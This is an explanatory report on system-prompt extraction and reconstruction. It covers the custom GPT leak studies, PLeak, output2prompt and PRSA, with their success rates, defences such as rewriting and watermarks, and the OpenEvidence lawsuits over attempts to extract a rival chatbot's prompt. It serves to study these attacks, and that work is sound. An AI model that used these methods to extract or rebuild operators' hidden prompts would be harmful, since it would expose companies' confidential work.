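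Breunig and his co-author compared the prompts of six coding agents that do much the same job and found large differences. Over a third of Cursor's prompt for GPT-5 dealt with personality and steering, while Kimi's prompt had no guidance on workflow. Much of the text in these prompts corrects a particular model's habits, and Cursor uses slightly different prompts for different models. A rival that copied a prompt for use with another model would therefore be copying fixes for problems its model may not have.

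They then had Claude Opus 4.5 work on programming problems, once with Claude Code's own prompt and once with the prompt from Codex. With its own prompt, Claude tried something, looked at what broke and fixed it. With the Codex prompt, it read the documentation first and then wrote the solution in one go. The borrowed prompt clearly changed how Claude worked, but Claude solved every problem in the sample with both prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether copying would help or hurt on harder tasks.

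Instructions don't even transfer reliably between one company's own models. Breunig describes a tester, Mike Taylor, whose saved instructions for making slides gave terrible results with Claude Fable. The slides improved after Taylor deleted a large part of the instructions. Anthropic advises customers to simplify or remove such instructions when they move to the newer models.

Extracted prompts don't contain everything a competitor might want. Edwin Ong ran 2,430 tests with versions of Claude Code and concluded that a coding agent's choice of framework or database for a new app comes from training data, the user's setup and other influences, and not, as programmers often assume, from hidden instructions.

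Structure and tool design are much easier to reuse. A newcomer can see how Anthropic divides work between agents, or when OpenAI makes an agent stop and ask for permission, and build something similar in its own words. One case suggests borrowing between large companies. Claude Code's prompt included an example of a brief reply, in which a user asks whether 11 is prime and gets a one-word answer. When Google released its own coding agent, Gemini CLI, in June 2025, its prompt had a matching example about the number 13. A programmer who compared the two suspected that someone had used a model to reword Anthropic's text. The resemblance is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show how much Google took or whether it improved Gemini CLI.

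Companies appear to have tolerated the archives. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* page, written in early 2026, no major company had sent a copyright takedown notice against asgeirtj's collection. The collection still listed Claude Code's prompt in October 2026.

Anthropic reacted very differently to the leak of Claude Code's source code. It sent copyright notices to GitHub, which at first reported acting against a network of about 8,100 repositories, or project pages. Anthropic later cut the request to one repository and 96 copies of it, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, which reposts a PCMag report. By then the code had spread widely, and heise's *Claude Code Leak* describes a rewritten version called claw-code. Fortune (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Code also exposed its code in February 2025, and that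 Anthropic took that down too.

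## Custom GPTs and the theft of prompts that are sold

In November 2023 OpenAI began letting customers build their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, by writing instructions and optionally uploading files. Since OpenAI supplied the model and the interface, anyone who copied the instructions and files had most of the product. The maker of a custom GPT therefore has much less protection than Vercel, whose technology chief said the leaked prompt for its v0 product was of little use without the company's tests, models and interface.

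Other people sell prompts as plain text. *PRSA*, a study of prompt theft by Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), reports that PromptBase, one of the largest marketplaces, offers more than 130,000. Each listing describes what the prompt does and shows one example input and its output. Sellers have to show some output to attract buyers, but someone who wants to copy the prompt can study that output too. *On the Effectiveness of Prompt Stealing Attacks on In-The-Wild Prompts*, by Tan, Shen and colleagues (2025), reports that the site's ten leading sellers had each sold over 2,400 prompts, priced from $2.99 to $16.99, and taken in more than $10,000.

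### Custom GPTs, from 2023 to their retirement

Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, tested 216 custom GPTs within weeks of the launch. OpenAI had made 16 of them, and the researchers sampled the other 200 from an online directory. They first queried an OpenAI interface that returned details not shown on a GPT's ordinary page, including the names and sizes of uploaded files. They then asked each GPT up to three times for its prompt and any files.

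| Type of GPT | Prompts obtained | Files obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Without a code interpreter | 90 of 96 | 10 of 10 |
| With a code interpreter | 120 of 120 | 14 of 14 |

A code interpreter lets the model run programs, which can also convert a file and offer it for download. The success rate was 97.2% overall for prompts and 100% for files, but the figure for files is based on only 24 cases. The researchers did know from the interface which files existed, so they could not easily have mistaken an invented file for a real one.

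Some of the prompts the researchers obtained contained an instruction not to share them. To test such instructions, four of the researchers tried to get past a popular one, with ten attempts each per GPT. All four got the protected file, whether or not the GPT had a code interpreter. All four also got the system prompt when the GPT had a code interpreter, but only one did when it had none. Removing the code interpreter from a GPT that did not need it was therefore a useful precaution for protecting the system prompt.

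Yu and colleagues told OpenAI before they published, and by the time they wrote the paper, direct queries to the interface no longer returned the hidden details. OpenAI later added access controls for the files, according to *When GPT Spills the Tea* (2025). That study also cites a test that got files from 41.2% of 1,000 GPTs. The new controls may partly explain the lower rate, but the two tests used different GPTs and attacks.

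OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs on all ChatGPT plans, according to its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, and encourages their makers to switch to plugins, which combine reusable instructions with connected apps. Koumpouras (2026), in *Το ChatGPT τελειώνει ένα από τα καλύτερα χαρακτηριστικά*, gives the date as December 11, 2026, though OpenAI warns that arrangements may vary by plan. The 2023 success rates therefore describe a product that is being retired, but the weakness is not confined to custom GPTs. Yang and colleagues noted in 2026 that attackers can often recover the system prompts of applications in public use.

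*PLeak* (2024) introduced the first automated method of prompt leaking, so attackers no longer have to write each request by hand. The method searches for requests that make a stand-in model reveal prompts the attacker already knows, then tries those requests on the real application. It also has the application reply in an altered form that the attacker can convert back, which may get the prompt past a filter that looks for its original wording. A model that reliably refused to reveal its prompt would still defeat this method.

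### What a rival could learn from a recipe assistant

Prompt reconstruction works even on a model that always refuses to reveal its prompt. Suppose a company runs a recipe assistant, and a rival asks it for five dinner recipes. All five answers give quantities in grams, although the rival asked for cups, and end with a tip for using leftovers. The two meat dishes come with a vegetarian version, and the one dish with peanuts comes with an allergy warning.

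The rival then puts similar requests to the same model without the assistant's prompt. Suppose the plain model adds a leftovers tip to one answer in 20. If the assistant had no instruction about leftovers, and each answer were independent, the chance of five tips in five answers would be

$$0.05^5 \approx 0.0000003,$$

or about 3 in 10 million. The rival can safely assume that the prompt asks for the tips. If the plain model warns about peanuts nine times out of ten, however, the allergy warning is almost no evidence of an instruction.

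| Instruction in the hidden prompt | Can the rival infer it from the five answers? |
|---|---|
| Use metric units | Yes, because the assistant did so against the user's request |
| End with a tip for leftovers | Yes, because the plain model rarely does |
| Offer a vegetarian version of meat dishes | Probably, though two dishes are a small sample |
| Warn about allergens | No, because the plain model does so anyway |
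| Recommend the owner's pans to anyone who asks about equipment | No, because the rival did not ask |
| Answer in rhyme after a secret word | No, unless the rival happens to use the word |
| Imitate three sample recipes | Perhaps their general style, but not their text |

Further questions would fill some of the gaps. For example, a rival who asked about frying pans would soon notice the recommendations. The secret word is much harder to find, and the exact wording of the prompt may be impossible to recover. But the rival may not need either to build a similar assistant.

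### Three methods of reconstruction

*Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Sha and Zhang, 2024) describes an attack that reconstructs a prompt from the answer it produced. A trained classifier first predicts whether the prompt was a direct question, gave the model a role, or included worked examples. If it predicts a role, a second classifier chooses among 15 roles, and if it predicts worked examples, a third estimates how many there were. ChatGPT then guesses the question behind the answer, and the attack adds the predicted role or newly written examples.

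Sha and Zhang used 600 prompts from two collections of questions, so the experiment did not involve a product's system prompt. On ChatGPT's answers to one collection, the first classifier was right 83.3% of the time, against 33.3% for random guessing. The role classifier was right 73.2% of the time. But they had matched roles to questions by topic, and when they assigned the roles at random, accuracy fell to 8.7%, close to the 6.7% expected from guessing. The classifier had probably learned which role suits a topic and had detected little of the role's effect on the answer.

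The reconstructed prompts for direct questions had an average semantic similarity of 0.832 to the originals. For prompts with roles, the method's first step, classification, raised the similarity of the resulting answers from 0.616 to 0.703. For prompts with worked examples, it lowered that similarity from 0.712 to 0.523, so ChatGPT's plain guess worked better.

A second method, output2prompt, trains a model specifically to work backwards. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, took the names and descriptions of 26,000 real GPTs and had GPT-3.5 write a plausible system prompt for each. They ran GPT-3.5 with each prompt and asked it ordinary questions, such as what it could do and how it differed from ChatGPT, until they had 64 short answers. From 25,000 of these sets, their model learned to estimate

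$$p(x \mid y_1, \ldots, y_n; \theta),$$

the probability of a prompt $x$ given the answers $y_1$ to $y_n$, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers adjusted in training. To save memory, the model reads each answer separately before combining them. Comparing every token with every other token in $n$ answers of length $l$ takes memory in proportion to $(nl)^2$. Reading the answers separately reduces this to $nl^2$, a 64-fold saving with 64 answers. Each model took about four hours to train on one graphics processor.

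On 1,000 held-out synthetic prompts, the average similarity was 98.1 out of 100, and GPT-4o judged that 99% of the reconstructions would probably produce similar outputs to the originals. Real prompts were harder to reconstruct. On 29 taken from actual GPTs, similarity was 89.9, and GPT-4o judged that 19 of the reconstructions (65.5%) would probably produce similar outputs. The reconstructions of real prompts rarely matched the originals' wording, scoring 6.4 out of 100 on a measure of shared phrases.

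A reconstructed prompt can also score high on similarity while missing detail. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on synthetic prompts averaging 433 tokens, the reconstructions averaged only 204, yet similarity was 97.4. They acknowledge that the method may fail to recover worked examples exactly. It would also miss a rule that depends on a secret word, like the rhyming rule in the recipe assistant.

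The 64 answers are also a practical obstacle, because a PromptBase listing offers only one example. The third method, PRSA, is designed for that situation. The PRSA paper illustrates the difficulty with a prompt for writing product advertisements in a colloquial style, with an attractive title, emoji and tags. Given only the prompt's output for a mobile phone, GPT-3.5 produced a reconstruction that requested an engaging advertisement for a mobile phone. The reconstruction left out the style and was useless for selling laptops.

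PRSA deals with the two faults separately. It starts with about 50 public prompts from the target's category, such as advertisements or email. For each one, a language model guesses the prompt, runs its guess, and compares the new output with the original. Over several rounds, PRSA collects the features that these guesses tend to miss, such as tone or structure, and then instructs the model to look for them in the target's output. Next, it finds words in the new prompt that come from the example input, such as "mobile phone", and replaces them with blanks for the user to fill.

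To check the results, the researchers bought 360 prompts from PromptBase, half written for GPT-3.5 and half for GPT-4. They also tested 100 popular GPTs whose makers claimed to have protected them against leaks. They counted a substitute as successful if its outputs were close enough to the original's in meaning, grammar and structure.

| Method | PromptBase, GPT-3.5 | PromptBase, GPT-4 | Protected GPTs |
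|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and Zhang | 6.7% | 17.8% | 14% |
| output2prompt | 8.3% | 8.9% | 39% |
| PLeak | Not applicable | Not applicable | 31% |
| PRSA | 31.7% | 46.1% | 52% |

Across both halves of the PromptBase sample, PRSA succeeded with about 140 of the 360 prompts, or 39%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to its rivals, but PRSA's advantage is still large. Output2prompt had only one answer to work from in the marketplace test, and the researchers had to rebuild Sha and Zhang's method from the published description. On the protected GPTs, PLeak tended either to fail or to recover the prompt almost perfectly, while PRSA more often produced a good approximation.

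One of the GPTs was Math, a calculator and tutor with over a million conversations. While reconstructing its prompt, the PRSA researchers found that entering the number 4 in calculator mode started a story told in pictures made of text characters. Math's developers confirmed both the hidden feature and the reconstructed prompt. However, someone using PRSA can ask an interactive application to describe itself, which they cannot do with a PromptBase listing.

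Tan and colleagues are more sceptical about all these methods. They point out that earlier experiments often used short questions written for research, whereas prompts shared by real users averaged 77 words. On 421 real prompts, Sha and Zhang's basic guess, PRSA and a third method all reached a semantic similarity of about 0.78, but recovered little of the wording. One original prompt was a detailed brief for a five-minute comedy routine about Russian propaganda, including its audience and purpose. The reconstruction scored 0.892, although it was only a single sentence asking for a routine that made fun of Putin and Russian politics.

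They then built a method that repeatedly compares the two outputs and revises the prompt. With GPT-4-turbo, output similarity rose to 0.953, but prompt similarity reached only 0.801. The revised prompts included details from the particular answer they were meant to reproduce. Such a prompt can closely imitate one answer but be a poor substitute for the original when a customer asks for something else.

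### Why refusing to reveal the prompt is not enough

A reconstruction method can work even if the model follows all its rules. The recipe assistant can refuse every question about its instructions and still add a tip for leftovers to each recipe, because its owner wants customers to have the tips. A filter for suspicious requests won't catch the method, because it uses ordinary requests for recipes, and a filter that checks the answers for the prompt's wording won't find any.

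The PRSA researchers explain the risk using mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. For a prompt $P$ and its output $Y$,

$$I(P;Y) = H(P) - H(P \mid Y).$$

Here $H(P)$ is an observer's uncertainty about the prompt before seeing the output, and $H(P \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty left afterward. The successful attacks tended to involve outputs that had higher mutual information with the prompt. PRSA can recover little from an output that mostly reflects the user's question, such as a simple factual answer, but a prompt that barely changes the output is also hard to sell.

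Defences against reconstruction therefore have to change the answers, which can make the product worse. Sha and Zhang tested three such defences and measured usefulness by how similar the defended answers were to the originals, where a score of 1 means the meaning is unchanged.

| Defence, tested on ChatGPT | Similarity of stolen prompt | Usefulness of answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.832 | 1 |
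| Instruction to answer without leaking the prompt | 0.600 | 0.723 |
| Rewriting each answer to frustrate the attack | 0.664 | 0.813 |
| Rewriting each answer in other words | 0.764 | 0.980 |

Unlike a plain refusal, the instruction reduced leakage here because it altered the ordinary answers. The mildest defence barely affected customers but did little against theft. Rewriting also requires the owner to run a model a second time for every answer.

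PRSA tested obscuring part of each output as a defense. Obscuring half of it reduced the similarity of meaning and grammar by more than 20%, but obscuring more than 30% made the text hard to read. That might be acceptable in a free sample on PromptBase, but it would not be in an assistant that people pay to use.

They also suggest replacing the written prompt with numerical vectors, which worked well against direct extraction in the 2026 test of real applications. This is less promising against reconstruction, because vectors that produce the same answers as the written prompt give a copyist the same evidence to work from. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2025) stated that there was not yet an effective countermeasure to the theft of system prompts.

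### Hidden marks that help prove copying

An owner who cannot prevent a prompt from being copied may still want to prove that it was. *PromptCARE* (2023) adds a hidden mark, or watermark, to the prompt that ordinary customers don't notice. To test a suspected copy, the owner sends it a query containing a secret key. If the copy includes the watermark, the key changes its output in a way that a statistical test can detect.

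Such a mark has to meet conflicting demands. It must survive attempts to remove it, such as swapping in synonyms, but it must not make the prompt work noticeably worse. The key must also look like part of a normal query, or the operator of the copy could filter it out. *PromptCOS* (2025) adds that the test must clearly separate marked from unmarked prompts, since a false alarm would mean accusing an innocent competitor. Its method relies only on the content of the answers, which matters because commercial services often hide the token probabilities that other tests could use.

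The PRSA paper tested whether PromptCARE's marks survived reconstruction. The researchers marked prompts in six categories, rebuilt them with PRSA, and tested the outputs of the successful copies. A p-value of at least 0.05 would have suggested the mark was present. A lower value means the outputs differed from those of a marked prompt by more than chance would explain. The values ranged from 0.0000019 to 0.013, so the researchers detected no mark in any category.

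This is expected because the mark is part of the prompt's text, and PRSA writes a new text that does the same job. A mark could help an owner if someone extracted their prompt and reused it word for word, but it is weak evidence against a rival who rebuilt the prompt from its answers. Results are better for prompts that generate pictures. *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* (2026) reports that its watermarks remained detectable even after the images were changed.

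### How much money sellers lose

There is little public evidence of economic harm. The experiments measure how well a prompt can be copied, not how many sales its owner loses. The PRSA researchers built working replicas of Math and a travel planner, but with their developers' permission. The three real-world attacks that Tan and colleagues cite to show that the threat is "not merely hypothetical" are academic papers, including Sha and Zhang's and an earlier version of PRSA.

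For prompts written for GPT-4, each successful theft with PRSA cost about 12% of the average purchase price, including the cost of failed attempts. At that rate, stealing a $5 prompt would cost about 60 cents. This estimate covers computing and model fees, but not the time of someone able to run the software.

But these figures also give reason to doubt that reconstruction is a major threat to marketplaces. Someone who wants to resell a $5 prompt can buy the exact text, whereas PRSA would save them $4.40 but fail more than half the time. Reconstruction makes more sense for someone who is copying hundreds of prompts or wants no record of the purchase. A seller who offers the text to anyone for a few dollars already relies mainly on buyers' honesty, and might struggle to call it a trade secret.

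Applications such as Math are more exposed, because their makers do not sell the prompt at all. A clone could take their users, and with them advertising or subscription revenue. Math's million conversations suggest an audience worth copying, but that count doesn't measure what Math earned or whether any clone reduced it. The PRSA paper reports that the worldwide market in prompt services was worth $374.9 million in 2024, with forecasts of more than $2 billion by the early 2030s. Those figures measure the size of the market and include no estimate of theft.

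The retirement of custom GPTs is probably a more immediate problem for their makers than copying. *Retiro de GPT personalizados* (Blanco, 2026) reports that links to the GPTs will stop working on December 11. Makers can move their instructions to a plugin, but OpenAI warns that people who could use a public GPT may not have access to its replacement.

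## OpenEvidence against its rivals: is extracting a competitor's prompt theft?

The researchers who copied the prompt of Math, a popular custom GPT, had its developers' permission. OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company whose chatbot answers doctors' questions from medical research, says its competitors never asked for permission. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Montreal company with a similar product. In June it sued Doximity, an online network for doctors, and a smaller company called Veracity-Health. It accused all three of improperly accessing its chatbot.

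By October 2026 OpenEvidence had dropped one suit and settled the other two, apparently before any court decided whether extracting a rival's prompt is theft. The arguments are most detailed in the filings against Pathway, which contain good evidence that Pathway's co-founder tried to get the prompt but very little that he succeeded.

### What OpenEvidence could show

OpenEvidence lets anyone ask two questions a week for free. Healthcare professionals get unlimited questions and a stronger model, also for free. To register, they give their National Provider Identifier (NPI), a ten-digit number that the US government assigns to healthcare providers.

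According to OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, Louis Mullie, opened an account in September 2024 with the NPI of a real practitioner in Florida. On November 9 he sent dozens of messages that mixed medical questions with requests for the system prompt. OpenEvidence presents a taunt he typed as proof of malice, but it also says in the complaint that the same taunt appears in well-known articles about prompt injection, so Mullie may just have been trying published examples.

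Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a single 15-minute chat. Mullie is a licensed doctor in Canada and so has no NPI. Pathway said he had registered under his real name and email address. It also alleged that OpenEvidence's technical lead of engineering, who is not a doctor, had registered with Pathway as one. Pathway did not deny that Mullie had asked for the prompt. In earlier letters it had called his messages "benign" and compared them to benchmarking, the ordinary practice of testing a competitor's product.

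OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway obtained all or part of the prompt, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their client suspects but cannot yet show. It said the full extent of the loss was unclear because Pathway might have used other accounts and hidden its activity. The complaint quotes eight of Mullie's messages and none of the chatbot's replies. Pathway said the replies all stated, in varying words, that the question was outside OpenEvidence's scope.

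That omission seriously weakens OpenEvidence's case. The company runs the chatbot and had a log of the messages, so it presumably had the replies too. A reply containing the prompt would have been its best evidence. The rest of its evidence was that Pathway had grown quickly and offered similar features. Pathway could have copied visible features by looking at them, and it had been selling a product for doctors since October 2021, a month before OpenEvidence was founded.

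*Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI* reports that OpenEvidence made a similar complaint against Doximity, accusing its engineers of posing as doctors to get the chatbot to reveal proprietary code. The defendants included Doximity's chief technology officer and its director of AI products.

### Can a text be secret if the product will recite it?

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal law OpenEvidence sued under, a trade secret must have economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Its owner must also take reasonable measures to keep it secret. To win, the owner must show that someone acquired the secret by improper means, or used or disclosed it.

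Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had never said what the secret was. In its complaint, OpenEvidence called the system prompt a "blueprint", a "brain" and a "crown jewel", but it did not describe the contents or give the court a copy under seal. The objection is fair, because the prompts of different chatbots have a lot in common and some companies publish theirs. A company cannot be expected to publish its secret in order to protect it, but OpenEvidence would at some point have had to identify the parts of its prompt that a competent rival could not have written unaided.

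The prompt's value is also open to doubt. In Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, called it "a really thin layer of instructions to customize an existing model" and said OpenEvidence's claims of damage seemed exaggerated. The complaint gives him some support, because it says the product is different in having a constant supply of newly published research, which nobody could obtain by copying the prompt. Still, a thin layer of instructions can have some value, and the law does not require a trade secret to be the main reason for a company's success.

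The harder problem is whether a system prompt is "readily" ascertainable by a rival if the product may output it on request. In *Trade Secrets 2026*, the lawyers Gershenson and Pope (2026) compare a system prompt to the source code of ordinary software. Source code can remain a trade secret after the program goes on sale, partly because it is difficult to work out from the finished program. A chatbot, however, might print its prompt. If a user with legitimate credentials gets the prompt by asking, Gershenson and Pope think a court could well find that it was readily ascertainable.

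Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, took a similar view in Bloomberg Law. She said a company cannot create a trade secret by forbidding reverse engineering and then releasing a public AI that reveals the information.

Whether extracting a competitor's prompt is theft should depend on the product. A confidentiality instruction is weak protection by itself, but repeated attacks have failed to extract a planted code from some newer models. A court could reasonably treat a prompt that any customer can get with one question differently from one that took an expert several weeks to extract.

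This leaves OpenEvidence with a problem either way. If its chatbot refused every request, as Pathway said, the prompt may well have been a secret, but Pathway did not acquire it. If the chatbot gave the prompt away, Pathway did acquire it, but OpenEvidence would have more trouble showing that the text was hard to get. OpenEvidence could still win in the second case, because the law requires only reasonable protection, and an owner can meet that standard even if a determined thief gets the secret.

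### What counts as reasonable protection

OpenEvidence listed the precautions it had taken. Its employees signed confidentiality agreements, and only a handful of them could see the prompt. The company encrypted its code, trained the model to resist prompt injection, forbade such attacks in its terms of use, and banned accounts it caught attempting them.

The agreements and the restricted access are standard evidence in a trade secret case, but they guard against disloyal employees, not against a customer who types a request into the chatbot. The precautions that help against extraction are the model's training, any filter on its answers, and the bans. A court would want to know how well these worked before November 2024.

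Nobody has settled how much a company must do to protect its prompt. Grimmelmann called it "almost impossible right now" to make a model keep to its guardrails. A judge might conclude from this that a prompt can't be a secret at all, or that a company which does what it can has done enough. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, expects courts to accept at some point that a developer took sufficient care even though a clever user got past its defences. Fabio Marino, an intellectual property lawyer, said that juries usually sympathise with an owner who makes a credible case that it tried to protect its secret.

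The standard for reasonable precautions is also likely to rise. Goldman cited a 1970 case in which an appeals court found that hiring a photographer to fly over a DuPont chemical plant under construction could be an improper way to learn its layout. Aerial photography was expensive then, but now anyone can look at satellite pictures for free. Precautions that were reasonable for a chatbot in 2024 may likewise look careless in a few years, particularly if more models resist extraction.

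### Does a false identity make the means improper?

The false NPI was the strongest part of OpenEvidence's trade secret claim. The act lists misrepresentation among the improper means of getting a secret, along with theft, bribery and espionage, but it expressly allows reverse engineering. Marino thought a user with legitimate access who only asked the right questions could argue that they had misappropriated nothing. Mullie could not easily make that argument, because he had entered somebody else's NPI.

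Even so, a court might ask whether the lie made any difference. Pathway said that Mullie could have typed the same messages into the public version without an account, though at two questions a week, 24 messages would have taken him 12 weeks. The account also gave him the stronger model. The false NPI saved Mullie time if both versions used the same system prompt, but OpenEvidence does not say whether they did. If the prompts differed, he could not have tried to extract the one he wanted without the false NPI.

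A person who registers honestly may still break the terms of use. Gershenson and Pope suggest that this could count as improper means, since the act also covers the breach of an existing duty. But the act refers to a duty to maintain secrecy, and a customer who promises not to probe a chatbot has not obviously promised to keep its secrets. This argument therefore seems weaker than the one about the false NPI.

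The main defence for everyone else is that extracting a prompt is reverse engineering. Grimmelmann described getting a model to reveal its prompt as "a competitive sport" and a common form of reverse engineering. Gershenson and Pope mention a YouTuber who spent a year with borrowed laboratory equipment and produced what he called a chemically identical copy of Coca-Cola, whose formula the company has kept secret for over a century. The law generally allows this kind of reverse engineering. In its complaint, OpenEvidence compared benchmarking to buying a competitor's soda and tasting it, and prompt injection to sneaking into the factory for the recipe.

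The comparison fits Mullie's false credential well but fits his questions less well, because OpenEvidence had built the chatbot to answer questions from strangers. Prompt reconstruction uses only a product's ordinary answers, which OpenEvidence calls "the proper subject of benchmarking". OpenEvidence may not have intended it, but by that reasoning a rival that inferred the whole prompt from the answers to honest medical questions would not have violated trade secret law, although it might have broken the terms of use.

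Pathway's simplest argument was that the act does not punish attempts. A court can forbid threatened misappropriation, which may be why OpenEvidence accused Pathway of having "acquired or threatened to acquire" the prompt. But OpenEvidence also wanted damages, and it is hard to see what loss it could have suffered if it still had its secret.

Judges have been strict about such gaps in other AI cases. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed for the second time xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of hiring xAI employees to get at xAI's code. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports the judge's reasoning that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. The Pathway complaint was stronger in one respect, because it quoted the defendant asking for what he was accused of taking.

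### Computer fraud, contract and circumvention

OpenEvidence's other claims depended less on whether the prompt was a secret.

| Claim | OpenEvidence's argument | Pathway's answer | Outcome in the Doximity suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Pathway used a false identity to go after the prompt | OpenEvidence named no secret and lost none | OpenEvidence dropped the claim in October 2025 |
| Computer fraud | The false NPI made the access unauthorised | The website was public | The judge let the claim proceed in January 2026 |
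| Breach of contract | Mullie broke the terms of use | The terms were not binding and the breach did no harm | The judge let the claim proceed in January 2026 |
| Circumvention | Mullie tried to get around technical protections | He used an ordinary account and ordinary messages | The amended complaint left it out |

OpenEvidence also claimed unfair competition under Massachusetts law. This claim largely repeated the trade secret allegations. Pathway objected that a Canadian typing in Canada had not acted "primarily and substantially" in Massachusetts, as that law requires.

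The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, lets a company sue someone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation, or exceeds the access they have, and obtains information that way. Pathway relied on *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a 2022 appeals court decision about copying public profiles, to argue that the act does not apply to public websites. This argument is only partly convincing because, although anyone could use OpenEvidence a little, Mullie had entered a part of the service that was open only to healthcare professionals.

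Pathway also cited *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision, for the rule that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the act. But Power Ventures lost that case because it kept entering Facebook's computers after Facebook had sent it a letter telling it to stop. OpenEvidence sent Pathway such a letter on December 19, 2024, and alleges that Pathway accessed the chatbot again afterwards. For anyone who extracts prompts, ignoring such a letter is probably a greater legal risk than the first attempt.

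The two companies also disagreed about harm. OpenEvidence said it had spent well over $5,000, the minimum loss for most such suits, on investigating and blocking the accounts. Pathway replied that the act covers only technological harm, such as crashes and corrupted files. OpenEvidence had a decent answer, because the act's definition of loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, but it would still have had to prove that there was an offence.

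The contract claim was the most straightforward. OpenEvidence's terms forbid impersonation and require accurate registration details, so Mullie broke them by entering the false NPI, whether or not he ever saw the prompt. Pathway answered that under Massachusetts law, terms do not bind people who never have to accept them. That may be true of casual visitors, but Mullie had registered, and the result could have depended on what the registration page showed him. Pathway's better argument was that OpenEvidence had not identified any money it lost because of the unsuccessful chat.

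OpenEvidence based its circumvention claim on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress was thinking of encryption and passwords. OpenEvidence argued that its login system and the chatbot's built-in refusals were also such measures. Pathway cited a 2024 ruling from the same federal court in Massachusetts that using a password in the normal way, even without permission, is not circumvention.

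Two later rulings help to show where refusals might fit. According to Sookman, a New York judge held in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* in December 2025 that a company does not circumvent anything by ignoring robots.txt, a file that websites use to ask automated visitors to stay away. A line in a system prompt telling the model to keep the prompt confidential is somewhat similar, since it is also a written request. But a trained model may refuse to reveal the prompt, while robots.txt has no effect on a program that ignores it.

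The other ruling involved SearchGuard, which Google uses to block automated copying of its search results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that the court classed SearchGuard as an access control because it blocks people from reaching content but does not control what they do with it afterwards. A model that refuses nearly all requests for its prompt looks more like SearchGuard than like robots.txt. No court appears to have applied either ruling to a prompt.

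### How the suits ended

In August 2025, Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, announced that it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit on October 23, before the judge had answered any of the questions above. It dropped the suit without prejudice, so it could sue again, and said it would be more efficient to pursue the same allegations in another suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). A week later, it told a California court that it had settled with Veracity-Health. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) does not give the terms.

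In September 2025 Doximity asked the judge to throw out the case, accusing OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", according to Law360. It also countersued for false advertising, defamation and violation of Massachusetts consumer protection law.

The best account of what followed is *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal note in Doximity's May 2026 annual report. Doximity was a party to the case, but a listed company has strong reasons to describe court orders accurately to investors. On October 29, 2025, OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint that added Pathway as a defendant and dropped the trade secret claim. OpenEvidence kept its claims of computer fraud and breach of contract, and also accused the defendants of unjust enrichment and trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's property.

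OpenEvidence gave up its trade secret claim even though it had described the prompt as its crown jewel. The reason is not public. The remaining claims may have been more attractive because they did not require OpenEvidence to prove that the prompt was a secret or to describe it to a competitor's lawyers.

On January 22, 2026, the judge dismissed the trespass claim and two counterclaims by Pathway, and let everything else continue, including all of Doximity's counterclaims. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would break the law. The judge therefore found OpenEvidence's claims of computer fraud and breach of contract plausible, but did not decide whether anyone at Doximity had committed either or whether anyone had obtained the prompt.

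Doximity wrote in May that the case was ongoing and that it could not predict the result. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reported on October 20 that the two companies had settled. The court appears not to have ruled on the merits in between. A rival considering extraction in late 2026 therefore has little more legal guidance than Mullie had, though it knows that OpenEvidence sued three companies and that a judge took part of OpenEvidence's case seriously.

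### What the same laws mean for researchers

Academics, journalists and hobbyists use many of the same techniques as Mullie, but usually with their own accounts and no product to improve. They are in a much better position because a researcher who registers honestly has made no misrepresentation, and one who doesn't compete with the company is unlikely to take customers from it. Agatha Liu, an intellectual property lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that hacking an AI to reveal its prompt was "not a good thing, but it's not terribly illegal".

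If a prompt is a trade secret and a researcher got it by improper means, publishing it is also misappropriation and could permanently destroy the secret. Researchers can often avoid this risk by reporting how many products leaked their prompts and keeping the texts private, as the team that tested 1,200 applications in 2026 did.

Breach of contract is the most likely problem, because terms of use can forbid research that is otherwise legal. OpenEvidence's terms ban attempts to get around its protective measures, and they ban searching the service with any tool, script or bot other than an ordinary web browser. Someone who typed a few questions by hand might avoid the ban on bots, but an automated questioner like JustAsk would clearly break it. A company may struggle to prove damages against an academic, but it can close the researcher's account without going to court.

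In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, to make two promises to people who test their systems in good faith and follow disclosure rules. The companies would not sue these researchers or suspend their accounts for the research. The promise not to suspend accounts may be more useful in practice, because losing access can end a project immediately. Both promises are voluntary, and one from OpenAI or Anthropic would not bind a company like OpenEvidence that builds on another company's model. Some companies already give narrower permission through bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws.

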